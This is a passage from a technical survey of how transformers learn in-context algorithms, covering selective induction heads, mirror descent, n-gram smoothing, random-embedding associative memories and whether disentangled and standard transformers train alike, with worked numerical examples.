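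The best possible prediction averages over the lags, weighting each by its probability given the sequence. In a long sequence, nearly all the weight falls on one lag, so it is enough to find that lag and apply P to the token at that distance. A network could also ignore this structure and count what followed every context, as an n-gram model does. With a vocabulary of S tokens and a longest lag of k, this requires a number of examples proportional to S^(k+1).

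Suppose a sequence is made of two tokens, A and B, and each token repeats the one k positions earlier with probability 0.9, where the lag k can be 1, 2 or 3. The sequence is A A B A A B A A B A.

The hand-built network has three layers. In the first, the token–token block of the merged attention matrix holds the logarithms of P. The position–position block holds a large positive number at distances 1, 2 and 3 and a large negative number everywhere else. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which undoes the logarithm, so position i attends to position i − k with weight

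p(i, k) = P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋ₖ) / (sum over the possible lags r of P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋ᵣ))

This number measures how well lag k explains token i compared with the other lags. For example, position 6 holds B, and the tokens at lags 1, 2 and 3 are A, A and B. B's probabilities given these tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. Because positions are one-hot, the position block that the head appends contains these weights.

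The second layer collects the records from the whole sequence, and here averaging can mix things up. Position i stores its weight for lag k in coordinate i − k, so the lag-2 weight of position 10 and the lag-1 weight of position 9 both sit in coordinate 8. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this with three heads that each attend to every third position. They leave out positions 1 to 3, whose tokens do not depend on earlier ones. The last position then holds these averages:

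| Second-layer head | Positions it averages | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 7, 10 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second | 6, 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Third | 5, 8 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Sum before rounding | | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.77 |

The third layer uses the sums to set its attention. To predict token 11, the network should copy from position 10 if the lag is 1, from position 9 if it is 2, and from position 8 if it is 3. One block of the attention matrix limits attention to these three positions. Other blocks, one per second-layer head, add up the coordinates that belong to each lag. For lag 3 and the first head, these are coordinates 1, 4 and 7 of the record at position 10. The network finds them using position 8's record of where the same head attended. The positions in that record are also three apart, so a fixed shift aligns the two records.

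Each position's score is its sum times a constant, β. If β is large, nearly all the attention goes to position 8, which holds A. The output matrix applies P to the copied token and gives A a probability of 0.9. D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head because evidence from the whole context determines where it copies from.

### Whether the highest sum belongs to the right lag

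The circuit compares lags by adding normalized probabilities, whereas a likelihood comparison multiplies the probabilities P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋ₖ). In the example, both methods choose lag 3, which has a posterior probability above 99.9%. For long sequences, the circuit chooses the correct lag whenever that lag has the highest average weight.

With two possible lags this is easy to show. Let u be the row of P for the token at the true lag and v the row for the token at the other lag. Given these two tokens, the true lag's expected weight exceeds the other's by

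½ · sum over tokens b of (u(b) − v(b))² / (u(b) + v(b))

which is never negative. D'Angelo and colleagues also prove the inequality when the tokens at the different lags are independent of one another, and for a version without normalization. They leave the general case open. In simulations with 12 lags between 1 and 30 and 1,000 random transition matrices, the true lag always had the highest expected weight.

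### What training found

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer networks on sequences of 128 tokens from an alphabet of five. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far predictions were from the true next-token probabilities. With enough second-layer heads to keep all the records separate, the hand-built network did as well as maximum likelihood, and trained networks of both kinds matched it. Two-layer standard networks failed with every combination of one and three heads they tried, and layers beyond the third did not help. With five lags, adding second-layer heads improved the standard network up to five heads and made no difference after that, as the construction predicts.

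For lags 3, 5 and 7, the hand-built, trained disentangled and trained standard networks have nearly identical attention patterns in the first and third layers. In the second layer, the trained networks show diagonal stripes similar to those of the hand-built network but group the positions differently. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this difference to the many valid ways of collecting the records.

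The gap is larger when the second layer has only one head. With three lags, the hand-built network then uses only about a third of the positions. Trained networks of both kinds predicted better than this, but the researchers could explain how only for two lags. With two lags, the two weights at each position add up to 1, so evidence for one lag is also evidence against the other. A single head can store some of the evidence at one candidate position and the rest at the other. The softmax responds to the difference between the two positions' scores, which depends on all the evidence.

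### When the lag changes from token to token

D'Angelo and Flammarion let the lag vary within a sequence. To generate each token, they draw a lag g with probability λ_g, then sample from a fixed matrix π given the token g places back. The mixture weights λ₁ to λ_m change from sequence to sequence. The right prediction is therefore an average of the predictions from all m lags, weighted by λ, rather than the prediction from any one lag.

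The Bayes-optimal estimate of λ is its posterior mean, which has no convenient formula. The paper's alternative is one step of mirror descent, a version of gradient descent suited to probabilities. Instead of adding a multiple of the gradient, it multiplies each weight by a factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

new λ_g ∝ λ_g · exp(η · ∂ℓ/∂λ_g)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the sequence and η is the step size. If all weights start at 1/m, the derivative is m times the sum of p(i, g) over positions, where p(i, g) is the same normalized probability as before. One step therefore gives

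λ_g ∝ exp(η · m · sum over i of p(i, g))

This is the same formula as the third-layer attention of the selective induction head, except for the names of the constants. The formula blends prediction rules when the constant is moderate and chooses one when the constant is large, as the selective induction head requires.

| Layer | What the hand-built network does | Part of the update |
|---|---|---|
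| 1 | Attends to the last m tokens in proportion to how well each explains the current one | Computes p(i, g) |
| 2 | Averages these numbers over the sequence | Gives the gradient, up to a constant |
| 3 | Attends to the last m tokens with weights from a softmax of the averages | Exponentiates and rescales |
| Output | Applies π to the blend of tokens | Makes the prediction |

One head per layer is enough because the distance vectors described earlier give each lag the same coordinate at every position, so averaging no longer mixes different lags.

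The ten-token example shows how close one step comes. The table uses the same matrix and assumes that all mixture weights were equally likely beforehand. It also includes one step of expectation–maximization (EM), another standard algorithm for such models. The EM step uses the second layer's averages directly as the new weights.

| Method | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
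| Choose the best lag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One step of mirror descent, η = ¼ | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| One step of EM | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Posterior mean | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one mirror descent step with step size η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with the posterior mean to first order when the gradient is small, which happens when the sequence contains little evidence. The gradient grows in longer sequences, and a fixed η would soon push all the weight onto one lag. A second theorem therefore gives a step size proportional to 1/T. Attention includes this 1/T factor automatically because it averages the terms that mirror descent adds.

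But with a constant β, the estimate settles at a value that generally differs from the true λ, no matter how long the sequence is. In the experiments, one step of mirror descent was close to the Bayes-optimal prediction for short sequences but fell behind for long ones. A few more steps narrowed the gap. Running mirror descent until it converges would give the maximum-likelihood estimate, which also predicts less well than the posterior mean.

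Trained three-layer networks, both disentangled and standard, matched the accuracy of the one-step estimator at lengths from 64 to 1,984 tokens. Their attention patterns also matched the hand-built ones. In the disentangled network, D'Angelo and Flammarion could also check a weight matrix, and they found that a softmax of the first layer's merged attention matrix was close to π.

However, the training setup favored this circuit. The hand-built network outputs a blend of probabilities, which a final softmax would distort, so the setup omitted the softmax and used squared error instead of cross-entropy. It also computed the loss only at the last position, so that one value of β would suffice. These choices make the comparison cleaner, but networks trained in the usual way might learn something else.

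The evidence for several steps of mirror descent is weaker. A five-layer disentangled network predicted about as well as two steps, with some variation between runs on long sequences. D'Angelo and Flammarion compare only performance here and do not say that the network carries out two steps.

### Counting partial matches

The third problem returns to n-gram models, where every sequence has its own rule for what follows each group of k tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens and k = 2, there are 25 possible contexts, so a sequence of 64 tokens contains each one about 2.5 times on average. Counting exact matches is then unreliable and gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed the context. Earlier proofs took the limit of very large attention scores, where the circuit counts exact matches. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo and colleagues show that with finite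 scores the same circuit smooths its counts.

As in the earlier n-gram circuits, k first-layer heads copy the previous tokens, and the second layer compares the last k tokens of the sequence with the k tokens before each position j. Each comparison has its own block of the attention matrix, which is a number β_r times the identity, so

score(j) = sum over r from 1 to k of β_r · 1[x_(T−r+1) = x_(j−r)]

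The softmax exponentiates this score, so each matching token multiplies the weight of position j by e^(β_r). The network outputs the weighted average of the tokens at these positions.

Take the sequence A B C B B A C A B with k = 2, so that the current context is A B, and let each match multiply the weight by 10:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | B | B | A | C | A | B |
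| Two tokens before it | A B | B C | C B | B B | B A | A C | C A |
| Matches with A B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The weights total 133, of which C has 101, A has 20 and B has 12. The network predicts C with probability 0.76, A with 0.15 and B with 0.09. Exact counting would give C a probability of 1 based on a single example.

Setting e^β = 1 + γ, with the same β for every match, shows which n-gram models this blends. A position with two matches has weight (1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ², so it counts once as an ordinary token, γ times for each token that matches, and γ² times for the matching pair. In the example, γ is 9. The overall token frequencies get a total weight of 7, single-token matches get 9 · 5 = 45, and the matching pair gets 9² = 81. The prediction is 5% unigram, 34% single-token and 61% trigram.

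Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, used in language models of the 1980s, similarly blends n-gram models of different lengths, but in fixed proportions. The attention circuit adjusts the proportions to each sequence. If the full context has never occurred, the trigram part disappears and the circuit relies on the shorter contexts. It also counts matches with gaps, such as the one at position 8, where the older token matches but the recent one does not.

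A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token allows another kind of smoothing. The hand-built network represents it by a vector with 1/S in every coordinate, and position gives it a constant score κ. It therefore adds e^κ/S to the weight of every token, whatever the sequence contains. If κ = kβ + log(αS), this is worth α exact matches per token. When β is large, the prediction for token m becomes

(N(m) + α) / (N + αS)

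where N(m) is how often m has followed the exact context and N is the number of times the context has occurred. In the example, α = 1 gives C a probability of ½ and A and B ¼ each.

### How trained networks smooth

The better kind of smoothing depends on how the sequences are generated. If the rules for different contexts are unrelated, adding constants to the exact counts is Bayes-optimal, and partial matches are useful only as a rough substitute. If contexts with the same last token tend to have similar rules, partial matches provide evidence about the current context's rule. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of data, with k = 2 and five tokens.

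When the rules were unrelated, networks without a BOS token spread their attention over exact and partial matches, while networks with one attended mainly to exact matches and the BOS token. When the rules were related, the networks used partial matches even with a BOS token. Their smoothing changed with the data and the available tokens as the theory suggests, which is better evidence than agreement in a single setting. However, the network trained without a BOS token on unrelated rules started with first-layer heads that already copied the right tokens, so that run tests only whether training finds the second layer.

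On the related rules, the researchers compared all three kinds of network at lengths from 32 to 1,024. The hand-built network had only two trainable numbers, β₁ for the most recent token and β₂ for the one before it. It predicted about as well as the fully trained disentangled and standard networks, and all three did much better than adding any of the fixed constants tested. Training made β₁ larger than β₂, which makes sense because contexts that share their most recent token have the most similar rules. The best values of β₁ and β₂ are unknown. For unrelated rules without a BOS token, an approximate formula in the paper gives β ≈ 2.0 at 64 tokens and 4.4 at 1,024, so matching should become stricter as evidence accumulates.

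D'Angelo and colleagues partly explain the form of the second layer with a symmetry argument like the earlier one for one-hot tokens. If the starting weights treat all tokens alike and the first layer already copies, the second layer can only learn to test whether two tokens are equal. The argument does not determine which pairs of positions the second layer compares or how strongly.

### What matching attention maps establish

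The three comparisons differ in how demanding they are for a standard transformer:

| | Selective head | Mirror descent | Partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Final width, disentangled | 2,128 (lags 1–3, three second-layer heads) | 68 (four lags) | 30 (k = 2) |
| Width, standard | 64 or 128 | 32 | 64 |
| MLP in the standard model | no | no | yes |
| Training loss | cross-entropy | squared error, last position | cross-entropy, last position |
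| Trained and hand-built predictions | equal with enough heads, trained better with one head | about equal | about equal |
| Attention maps | differ in layer 2 | closely aligned | same pattern in both layers |

In all three studies, a standard transformer with learned embeddings produces much the same attention maps as the disentangled one, so the circuits do not depend on the concatenated stream. The strongest evidence comes from the selective head. A standard network of width 64 cannot assign a separate coordinate to each of 128 positions, yet it predicts as well as the disentangled network, whose final width is 2,128. In the study of partial matches, the standard network is wider than the disentangled one and could keep every block separate. That comparison shows that the circuit also forms in a network with an MLP and layer normalization, but it provides little evidence about crowding.

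An attention map does not show what a head copies. In the mirror-descent circuit, the last position's second-layer attention is uniform over all positions except the first few. An untrained head whose scores are all zero produces almost the same map, so a matching map in this layer is evidence for the circuit only if the averaged vectors contain the first layer's weights.

The selective head's third layer is more informative because its attention changes with the input. D'Angelo and colleagues tested trained networks on sequences with each possible lag, and the attention moved to the matching position each time. The networks must therefore have computed the lag, though not necessarily by adding normalized probabilities.

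Different circuits can also have the same attention pattern in one layer. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) constructs a two-layer network that outputs the transition frequencies for every token at once, using one head in the first layer and one head per vocabulary token in the second. An ordinary induction head outputs only the current token's transition frequencies. Both circuits use the same previous-token attention pattern in the first layer.

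For longer contexts, *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses a single first-layer head, whereas the circuit for partial matches uses k heads. The paper also plots the difference between the trained second-layer attention and the attention of an ideal k-gram estimator, which shows mismatches more clearly than two heatmaps side by side. Even a perfect match between the two would not show whether one first-layer head or several had supplied the context.

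The selective network with fewer second-layer heads than lags is still the least understood case. There, the trained model outperforms the hand-built solution. Replacing the trained second-layer attention pattern with the hand-built one and measuring how much the predictions change would show how much the network depends on the difference between the two patterns.

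## Random embeddings as an approximate substitute for separate coordinates

The standard transformer that learned the selective induction head was too narrow to give every position its own coordinate, but it could still assign each one a distinct direction. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually orthogonal vectors but many more nearly orthogonal ones, and choosing vectors at random is enough to find them. An additive stream can therefore keep its messages approximately separate, with some interference.

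### Why random vectors barely overlap

The inner product, or overlap, of two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d. All directions are equally likely, so we can rotate the space until u is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap is then the first coordinate of v, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each square averages 1/d.

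For d = 1,024, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. Some pairs overlap more. Overlaps are roughly normally distributed, so the chance that one exceeds z/√d is about e^(−z²/2). Since n vectors form about n²/2 pairs, the largest overlap among them is usually just below

√(4 ln n / d)

For 10,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, this is 0.19. Widening the stream reduces the overlaps slowly, because halving them takes four times the width.

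### How a random value matrix labels a copy

In the earlier two-token example, the messages collided because the first head's value matrix V was the identity, so a copy of A was identical to A itself. If the entries of V are instead independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, then for a unit vector x, each coordinate of Vx also has variance 1/d, and Vx has a length of about 1. Vx points in a random direction unrelated to x, so their overlap is only about 1/√d. V also roughly preserves inner products, so copies of different tokens remain nearly orthogonal to one another.

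If A and B have random embeddings x_A and x_B, the stream now holds x_B + Vx_A where B follows A, and x_A + Vx_B where A follows B. A later layer can test whether the previous token was A by taking the inner product with Vx_A, which is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. A second head with a different random matrix produces another set of copies. Multiplying by V is therefore like writing to a new block, except that the blocks overlap slightly.

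The interference grows with the number of messages. If the stream is a sum of k random unit vectors, testing for the first one gives

h · u₁ = 1 + u₁ · u₂ + … + u₁ · u_k

The signal is 1. The other k − 1 terms have random signs, so their sum has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). With d = 1,024, this noise is 0.06 for 5 messages and 0.25 for 65.

To identify a token, the network must also rule out all the other tokens in the vocabulary. With S tokens, the highest score of a wrong one is about √(2k ln S / d). This is below 1 only if

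d > 2k ln S

With 50,000 tokens, each message therefore takes about 22 dimensions, compared with 50,000 for a one-hot block. A stream of width 1,024 can hold at most about 47 messages, and fewer if they are to be read reliably, because the right token's score fluctuates too.

Random embeddings can replace separate coordinates in fewer dimensions only when most of the possible tokens are absent. A one-hot block can hold exact weights for all 50,000 tokens at once, but random d-dimensional vectors cannot. If a head averages T different tokens equally, each contributes a signal of 1/T against noise of about 1/√(Td), so the noise exceeds the signal once T exceeds d. This matters at the start of training, when attention is nearly uniform.

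### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe how weight matrices can use such vectors. For a unit vector u, the outer product v uᵀ is a matrix that turns u into v and turns any vector orthogonal to u into zero. A sum of outer products stores many such associations and works as an associative memory:

W = sum over i and j of αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

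If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, vⱼᵀ W uᵢ is close to αᵢⱼ, the strength of the association.

An induction head needs three of these memories. Let x_a be the embedding of token a, p_t that of position t, and y_a the vector that the network compares with its final result to score token a. Let V₁ and V₂ be the random value matrices of the two heads. Then the first attention matrix, the second attention matrix and the output matrix are

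A₁ = sum over t of p_t p_(t−1)ᵀ

A₂ = sum over a of x_a (V₁x_a)ᵀ

O = sum over a of y_a (V₂x_a)ᵀ

The formulas serve the same function as the three blocks of Construction 1 for a chain. With one-hot vectors in separate coordinates, the sum of x_a x_aᵀ is the identity matrix, and the formulas reduce to those blocks. With random vectors, every association involves all coordinates of the matrix, so the structure is visible only after multiplying by the embeddings on both sides.

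Bietti and colleagues tested this picture by freezing the embeddings and the value matrices V₁ and V₂ at random values and training the rest. Their sequences were 256 characters long, with 65 different characters and frequencies taken from Shakespeare. Each sequence had a few trigger characters. Each trigger was always followed by one randomly chosen character, which the network had to predict from the trigger's second occurrence on. The stream was 128 wide, while a disentangled transformer with two layers of one head would need 4 · (65 + 256) = 1,284 coordinates. Typical overlaps were about 0.09. Trained on these predictions alone, the network still reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its matrices largely matched the three formulas, though associations for late positions were weaker. A version with trained embeddings, an MLP and layer normalization learned similar associations.

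### An induction head in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also calculate how gradient descent could find these matrices in three steps, one for each matrix. The calculation depends on how a matrix learns when its input is a sum of messages. Starting from zero, with all answers equally likely, one gradient step with learning rate η adds for each answer a

(η/S) · y_a · (average input when the answer is a − overall average input)ᵀ

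A message unrelated to the answer has the same average in both terms, so it cancels. For example, if the input is x_a + p_t and the position t is random, the matrix learns to associate x_a with y_a and to ignore the position.

In the simplified task, each sequence has one trigger and ends at its second occurrence. The answer is the token that followed the first occurrence.

1. The output matrix O learns first. Attention is uniform, so the second head returns an average of the whole sequence. When the answer is a, the sequence is certain to contain a, which makes V₂x_a stand out from the overall average. The step stores the association between V₂x_a and y_a, although predictions stay near chance because the average contains all the other tokens too.
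2. The second attention matrix A₂ now benefits from attending to the answer. The answer comes directly after the trigger, so the first head's average at that position contains more of the trigger than it does at a typical position. The step therefore strengthens the match between the current token and its copy.
3. The first attention matrix A₁ learns last. A stronger copy of the trigger at the answer's position improves the match, and the trigger is always one place back, so the step associates p_t with p_(t−1).

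Large steps then sharpen the attention. The order matches that of γ, β and α in the item–label task. Freezing experiments support this order, since training the attention matrices had no effect until the output matrix had learned its associations.

The theorem is informal and highly idealized. It uses the population loss and treats nearly orthogonal vectors as orthogonal, without bounding the error at a given width. It also separates some messages by hand. In the second step, the keys contain only the first head's copies, while the queries and values contain only the original embeddings. In the third step, the first layer's scores use only positions, and its values use only tokens. A concatenated model with fixed zero blocks imposes the same separation, so these two steps do not show that random vectors could provide it.

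The calculation also requires a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length. The error bound for the second step is small only if S is much larger than T², but the experiments used 65 characters and 256 positions. Nichani and colleagues call the result of Bietti and colleagues heuristic, and their own theorem covers sequences much longer than the alphabet.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) uses the third step to explain why the previous-token head is weaker at late positions. Under uniform attention, position t gives each earlier position a weight of 1/t, so the association between p_t and p_(t−1) is proportional to 1/t. If the keys contain vectors for distances instead of absolute positions, one vector for "one place back" serves the whole sequence. This makes the head equally strong at every position, but the head no longer works for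 tokens that did not occur in training. Wang and Sato assume that overlaps are exactly zero, so they do not cover interference either.

### Training with finite width and finite data

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, do calculate the interference, for a task that resembles the second layer of an induction head. One token in a random sequence carries an additional trigger vector, as if an earlier layer had marked it. A one-layer model must find this token and output its partner under a fixed one-to-one mapping. Training consists of three gradient steps on N sequences. For the attention-only model, it succeeds, up to logarithmic factors, if

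1/(S T²) ≥ 1/(N √T · d · min(d, T)) + 1/(N √(S d) · min(d, T))

The left side is the signal that the attention weights receive about the trigger. On the right, the first term is noise from the limited sample, and the second is a bias from the token vectors not averaging to exactly zero. Both shrink as either N or d grows, so a narrower stream needs more data.

The smallest width that can store the mapping is about √S. At that width, the formula implies that the minimum amount of data, about S log S sequences, is enough if T is below S^(5/8). For S = 50,000 tokens, that limit is about 860 positions, ignoring logarithms. Longer sequences need a wider stream or more data. Vural and colleagues prove a lower bound suggesting that the trade-off is partly unavoidable for methods that use only gradient information from the untrained model. They also find similar scaling in experiments with longer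 training.

### How many associations one matrix can hold

Suppose a d × d matrix stores N associations, each between a random input vector and its own random output vector. When we look one up, each of the other N − 1 outer products contributes the product of two overlaps, typically about 1/d in size. The total noise is about √N/d, so N can grow almost as fast as d², whereas one-hot vectors limit N to d. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that all N associations are retrievable with high probability if d² exceeds N by a logarithmic factor.

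A rough calculation gives more than 10,000 associations at width d = 1,024, compared with 1,024 for one-hot vectors. The proven guarantee is weaker. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), it requires d² ≫ N(log N)⁴ for N associations, which would allow only about 600 at that width even with a constant of 1. Trained matrices did better in experiments by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, where d² needed to grow only like N log N.

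This capacity applies when the input is a single message. If the input is a sum of k messages, the noise rises to about √(kN)/d and the capacity falls by a factor of k. Capacity also falls if the head is narrower than the stream, since a matrix of rank m can store only about m · d associations. A head of width 64 in a stream of width 1,024 therefore has a sixteenth of the capacity of a full matrix.

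These limits matter less for the matching step of an induction head, because it does not have to store each token separately. If A₂ is V₁ᵀ, the score between tokens a and b is (V₁x_a) · (V₁x_b), which is close to x_a · x_b even if the matrix has learned nothing about these tokens. The noise is then about 1/√d for any vocabulary size. Arbitrary pairings, such as facts or unrelated input and output vectors, still have to be stored individually.

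### How errors pass through softmax and depth

Consider a previous-token head with the matrix A₁ in a stream that holds the sum of a token and a position vector. The score of the right position is about 1. The score of a wrong one is about 0, with a variance of roughly

4/d + 4T/d²

The first part comes from the two outer products that involve the query's or the key's own position, and the second from all the others. For d = T = 1,024, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the largest of about a thousand wrong scores is around 0.33, so the right position still scores much higher than any other.

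The softmax can remove most of this noise. If we multiply all scores by β = 10, the right position among 1,024 typically gets about 94% of the attention, compared with 96% without interference. At β = 20, it gets more than 99.9% with or without interference. The head then copies almost entirely from the right position, so the errors in its scores barely affect the next layer. However, if noise gives a wrong position the highest score, a larger β gives that position even more attention.

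Circuits that need graded weights are more sensitive to errors in the scores. An error of ε in a score multiplies the attention weight by e^(βε) before normalization. In the earlier example of partial matches, each match multiplied a position's weight by 10, so β was about 2.3. An error of 0.09 would change that weight by about 23%. Random embeddings are therefore a better substitute for separate coordinates when a head selects one position than when it blends evidence from many.

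MLPs can also remove noise. Bietti and colleagues note that a unit filters out small overlaps if it outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Attention-only models have no such step between layers.

Depth also adds messages. A head that copies the whole stream through a random value matrix copies every message in it, so the number of messages grows as fast as the number of blocks in a concatenated stream. Random directions reduce the dimensions each message needs, but not the number of messages. An additive network of ordinary width can work only if its value matrices discard most of their input or its heads write very little.

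### How wide is wide enough

Muşat and colleagues equate a concatenated stream with a very wide, almost orthogonal additive one. This equivalence is exact at finite width for suitably chosen directions. For random directions, it holds only as the width d goes to infinity, because overlaps of about 1/√d remain at every finite width.

Overlap need not cause errors if there are no more vectors than dimensions. Take u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with u₁ and 0 with u₂, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. A layer that reads with these corrected vectors can recover both messages exactly. Such vectors exist whenever the original ones are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are if their number does not exceed d.

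The additive transformer that Muşat and colleagues analyzed is in this comfortable range, since it had eight times as many dimensions as directions. If the directions were random, their typical overlap would be 0.02. Their timing theorem assumes exactly orthogonal inputs, which they justify by either a very large dimension or a linear correction of the inputs. Their remark holds to a good approximation for such a model. It is less reliable for a network with far more messages than dimensions, where layers can't cancel every overlap and interference stays low only if few messages are present at once.

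### A test at width 30

Nichani and colleagues trained an additive transformer under much tighter conditions, on their task with 10 tokens and 20 positions. The model had two attention layers with one head each, an MLP of width 30 between them, and a stream of width 30. The embeddings were random and fixed, with a typical overlap of 1/√30, or about 0.18. The first layer's attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, still approximately matched the causal graph.

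This is a weaker test of interference than the overlap suggests. The 30 embeddings are linearly independent in 30 dimensions, so the first layer could in principle compute the same scores as a disentangled model, though it might need large weights. After the first head adds its copies, 30 dimensions are too few, because the induction head would need 50 to keep the coordinates separate. The later layers therefore had to work with some overlap or discard information. The first layer still learned the graph, which shows that the later layers supplied a useful training signal.

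In an additive model, a token's vector can affect scores that should depend only on position, and the average over many sequences hides this variation. Nichani and colleagues report no accuracy or average attention to the parent for this model. The match was also imperfect for the random graph, where positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

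### Compressing a stream with separate coordinates

Lindner and colleagues took transformers compiled by Tracr, whose variables have separate coordinates, and compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only one matrix, which translates between the original D coordinates and d compressed ones wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The training loss penalizes both errors in the final output and differences between each layer's output and its output in the original model.

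Their first program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the token x and the two computed variables mostly kept separate directions. The other tokens disappeared because the program doesn't need them. The position vectors overlapped, which does little harm because only one is present at a time. Much of the saving therefore came from dropping information, and overlap was greatest where it did the least harm, whereas a random projection would treat all 14 coordinates alike.

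The second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for a token's target position, which the original stored as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seemed to store as a single number. Correct answers therefore do not guarantee that a narrower stream encodes variables in the same way.

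Compressed Tracr models still differ from trained ones in other ways. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that compression leaves the network's structure unchanged, including components whose weights are all zero. The experiment shows how a learned code can fit a known computation into fewer dimensions. It does not test whether training could find the algorithm in a compressed residual stream, because the frozen layers already contain it.

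## Whether equal expressive power means equal training dynamics

The training theorems for disentangled transformers describe gradient descent on a network that practitioners do not use. Researchers often connect these theorems to ordinary transformers by citing Nichani and colleagues' proof that the two designs can compute the same functions. But gradient descent also depends on how the weights produce a function, so the two designs may still learn at different speeds, pass through different stages, or end at different solutions.

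### The argument and its missing premise

Written out, the argument is:

1. Any function that an attention-only additive transformer can compute, a concatenated one can compute too, and the reverse holds if the additive stream is wide enough.
2. Gradient descent on the concatenated transformer, from certain starting weights, leads to a certain circuit.
3. Therefore, gradient descent on the additive transformer leads to the same circuit.

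The first statement comes from Theorem 3 and the second from a training theorem. The conclusion also requires that the path of training depend only on which functions a model can compute.

Researchers rarely state the premise that equal expressive power means equal training dynamics. Nichani and colleagues write that "given this equivalence" they study the disentangled transformer for the rest of their paper, which includes their training theorem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* notes that Chen and colleagues had already adopted the architecture because it is easier to analyze, but ease of analysis is not evidence that the two designs train alike.

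In their 2026 paper on n-gram smoothing, D'Angelo and colleagues call disentangled transformers "a faithful object of theoretical study", citing the equivalence. That equivalence is enough for their main result, which concerns a network with hand-chosen weights, because some additive transformer computes the same function as that network. Their conclusions about training rest on experiments that include standard transformers.

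The equivalence also means that the two designs can reach the same lowest loss if the additive stream is wide enough. It is therefore reasonable to form a hypothesis about training in the simpler model and then test it in an ordinary one. However, the theorem cannot replace that test. A training path carries over only if the translation between the two sets of weights turns each gradient step in one model into the matching step in the other. The translation in Theorem 3 multiplies several of the additive model's matrices together, and multiplication does not preserve gradient steps.

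### One weight or a product of two

A model with a single number w shows the problem. Let the loss be ½(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1, and let training be continuous in time. If we train w directly, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = 1 − w

Starting from 0, w = 1 − e^(−t), which reaches ½ at time ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now write w as a product uv and train u and v instead. The model can still produce every value of w, but the chain rule gives

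du/dt = v(1 − w)

dv/dt = u(1 − w)

dw/dt = (u² + v²)(1 − w)

The direct model does not have the factor u² + v². If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the factor is 2w. When both start at 0.01, w starts at 0.0001 and first grows at about 1/5,000 of the speed of the direct model. After a long plateau and a sudden rise, w reaches ½ at about time 4.6.

| Trained weights | Starting values | Time until w = ½ |
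|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0.69 |
| u and v | 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.6 |
| u and v | 0 and 0 | never |
| u and v | 1 and 0 | 0.60 |

In the third row, each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero and neither weight changes. In the fourth row, the product also starts at zero, but u starts large, and training is slightly faster than in the direct model. All four models start with nearly or exactly the same function, and all can represent the same minimum.

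No constant learning rate makes the curves match, because the speed factor in the second row rises from 0.0002 to 2 during training.

The third row matters because several results about disentangled transformers rely on training that starts with all weights at zero. Nichani and colleagues started this way in their main experiments, and Muşat and colleagues assume it in their proof that training stays in 19 dimensions. Training can move a merged attention matrix away from zero, but if separate query and key matrices both start at zero, the attention scores never change, so an ordinary transformer cannot learn attention patterns from this starting point.

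### Which of several solutions training finds

When many settings of the weights give the same loss, the parameterization also influences which one training reaches. For example, if the loss is ½(1 − a − 2b)² for two weights a and b, every pair with a + 2b = 1 has zero loss.

When a and b are trained directly from zero, b always grows twice as fast as a, so training ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. This is the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squares. If each weight is instead a product of two numbers that start at 0.01, each weight grows in proportion to its current size, and b's proportional growth rate is twice a's. By the time a has grown by a factor of 70, b has grown by a factor of nearly 5,000. Training ends at about a = 0.007 and b = 0.496.

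| | a | b | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Products | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

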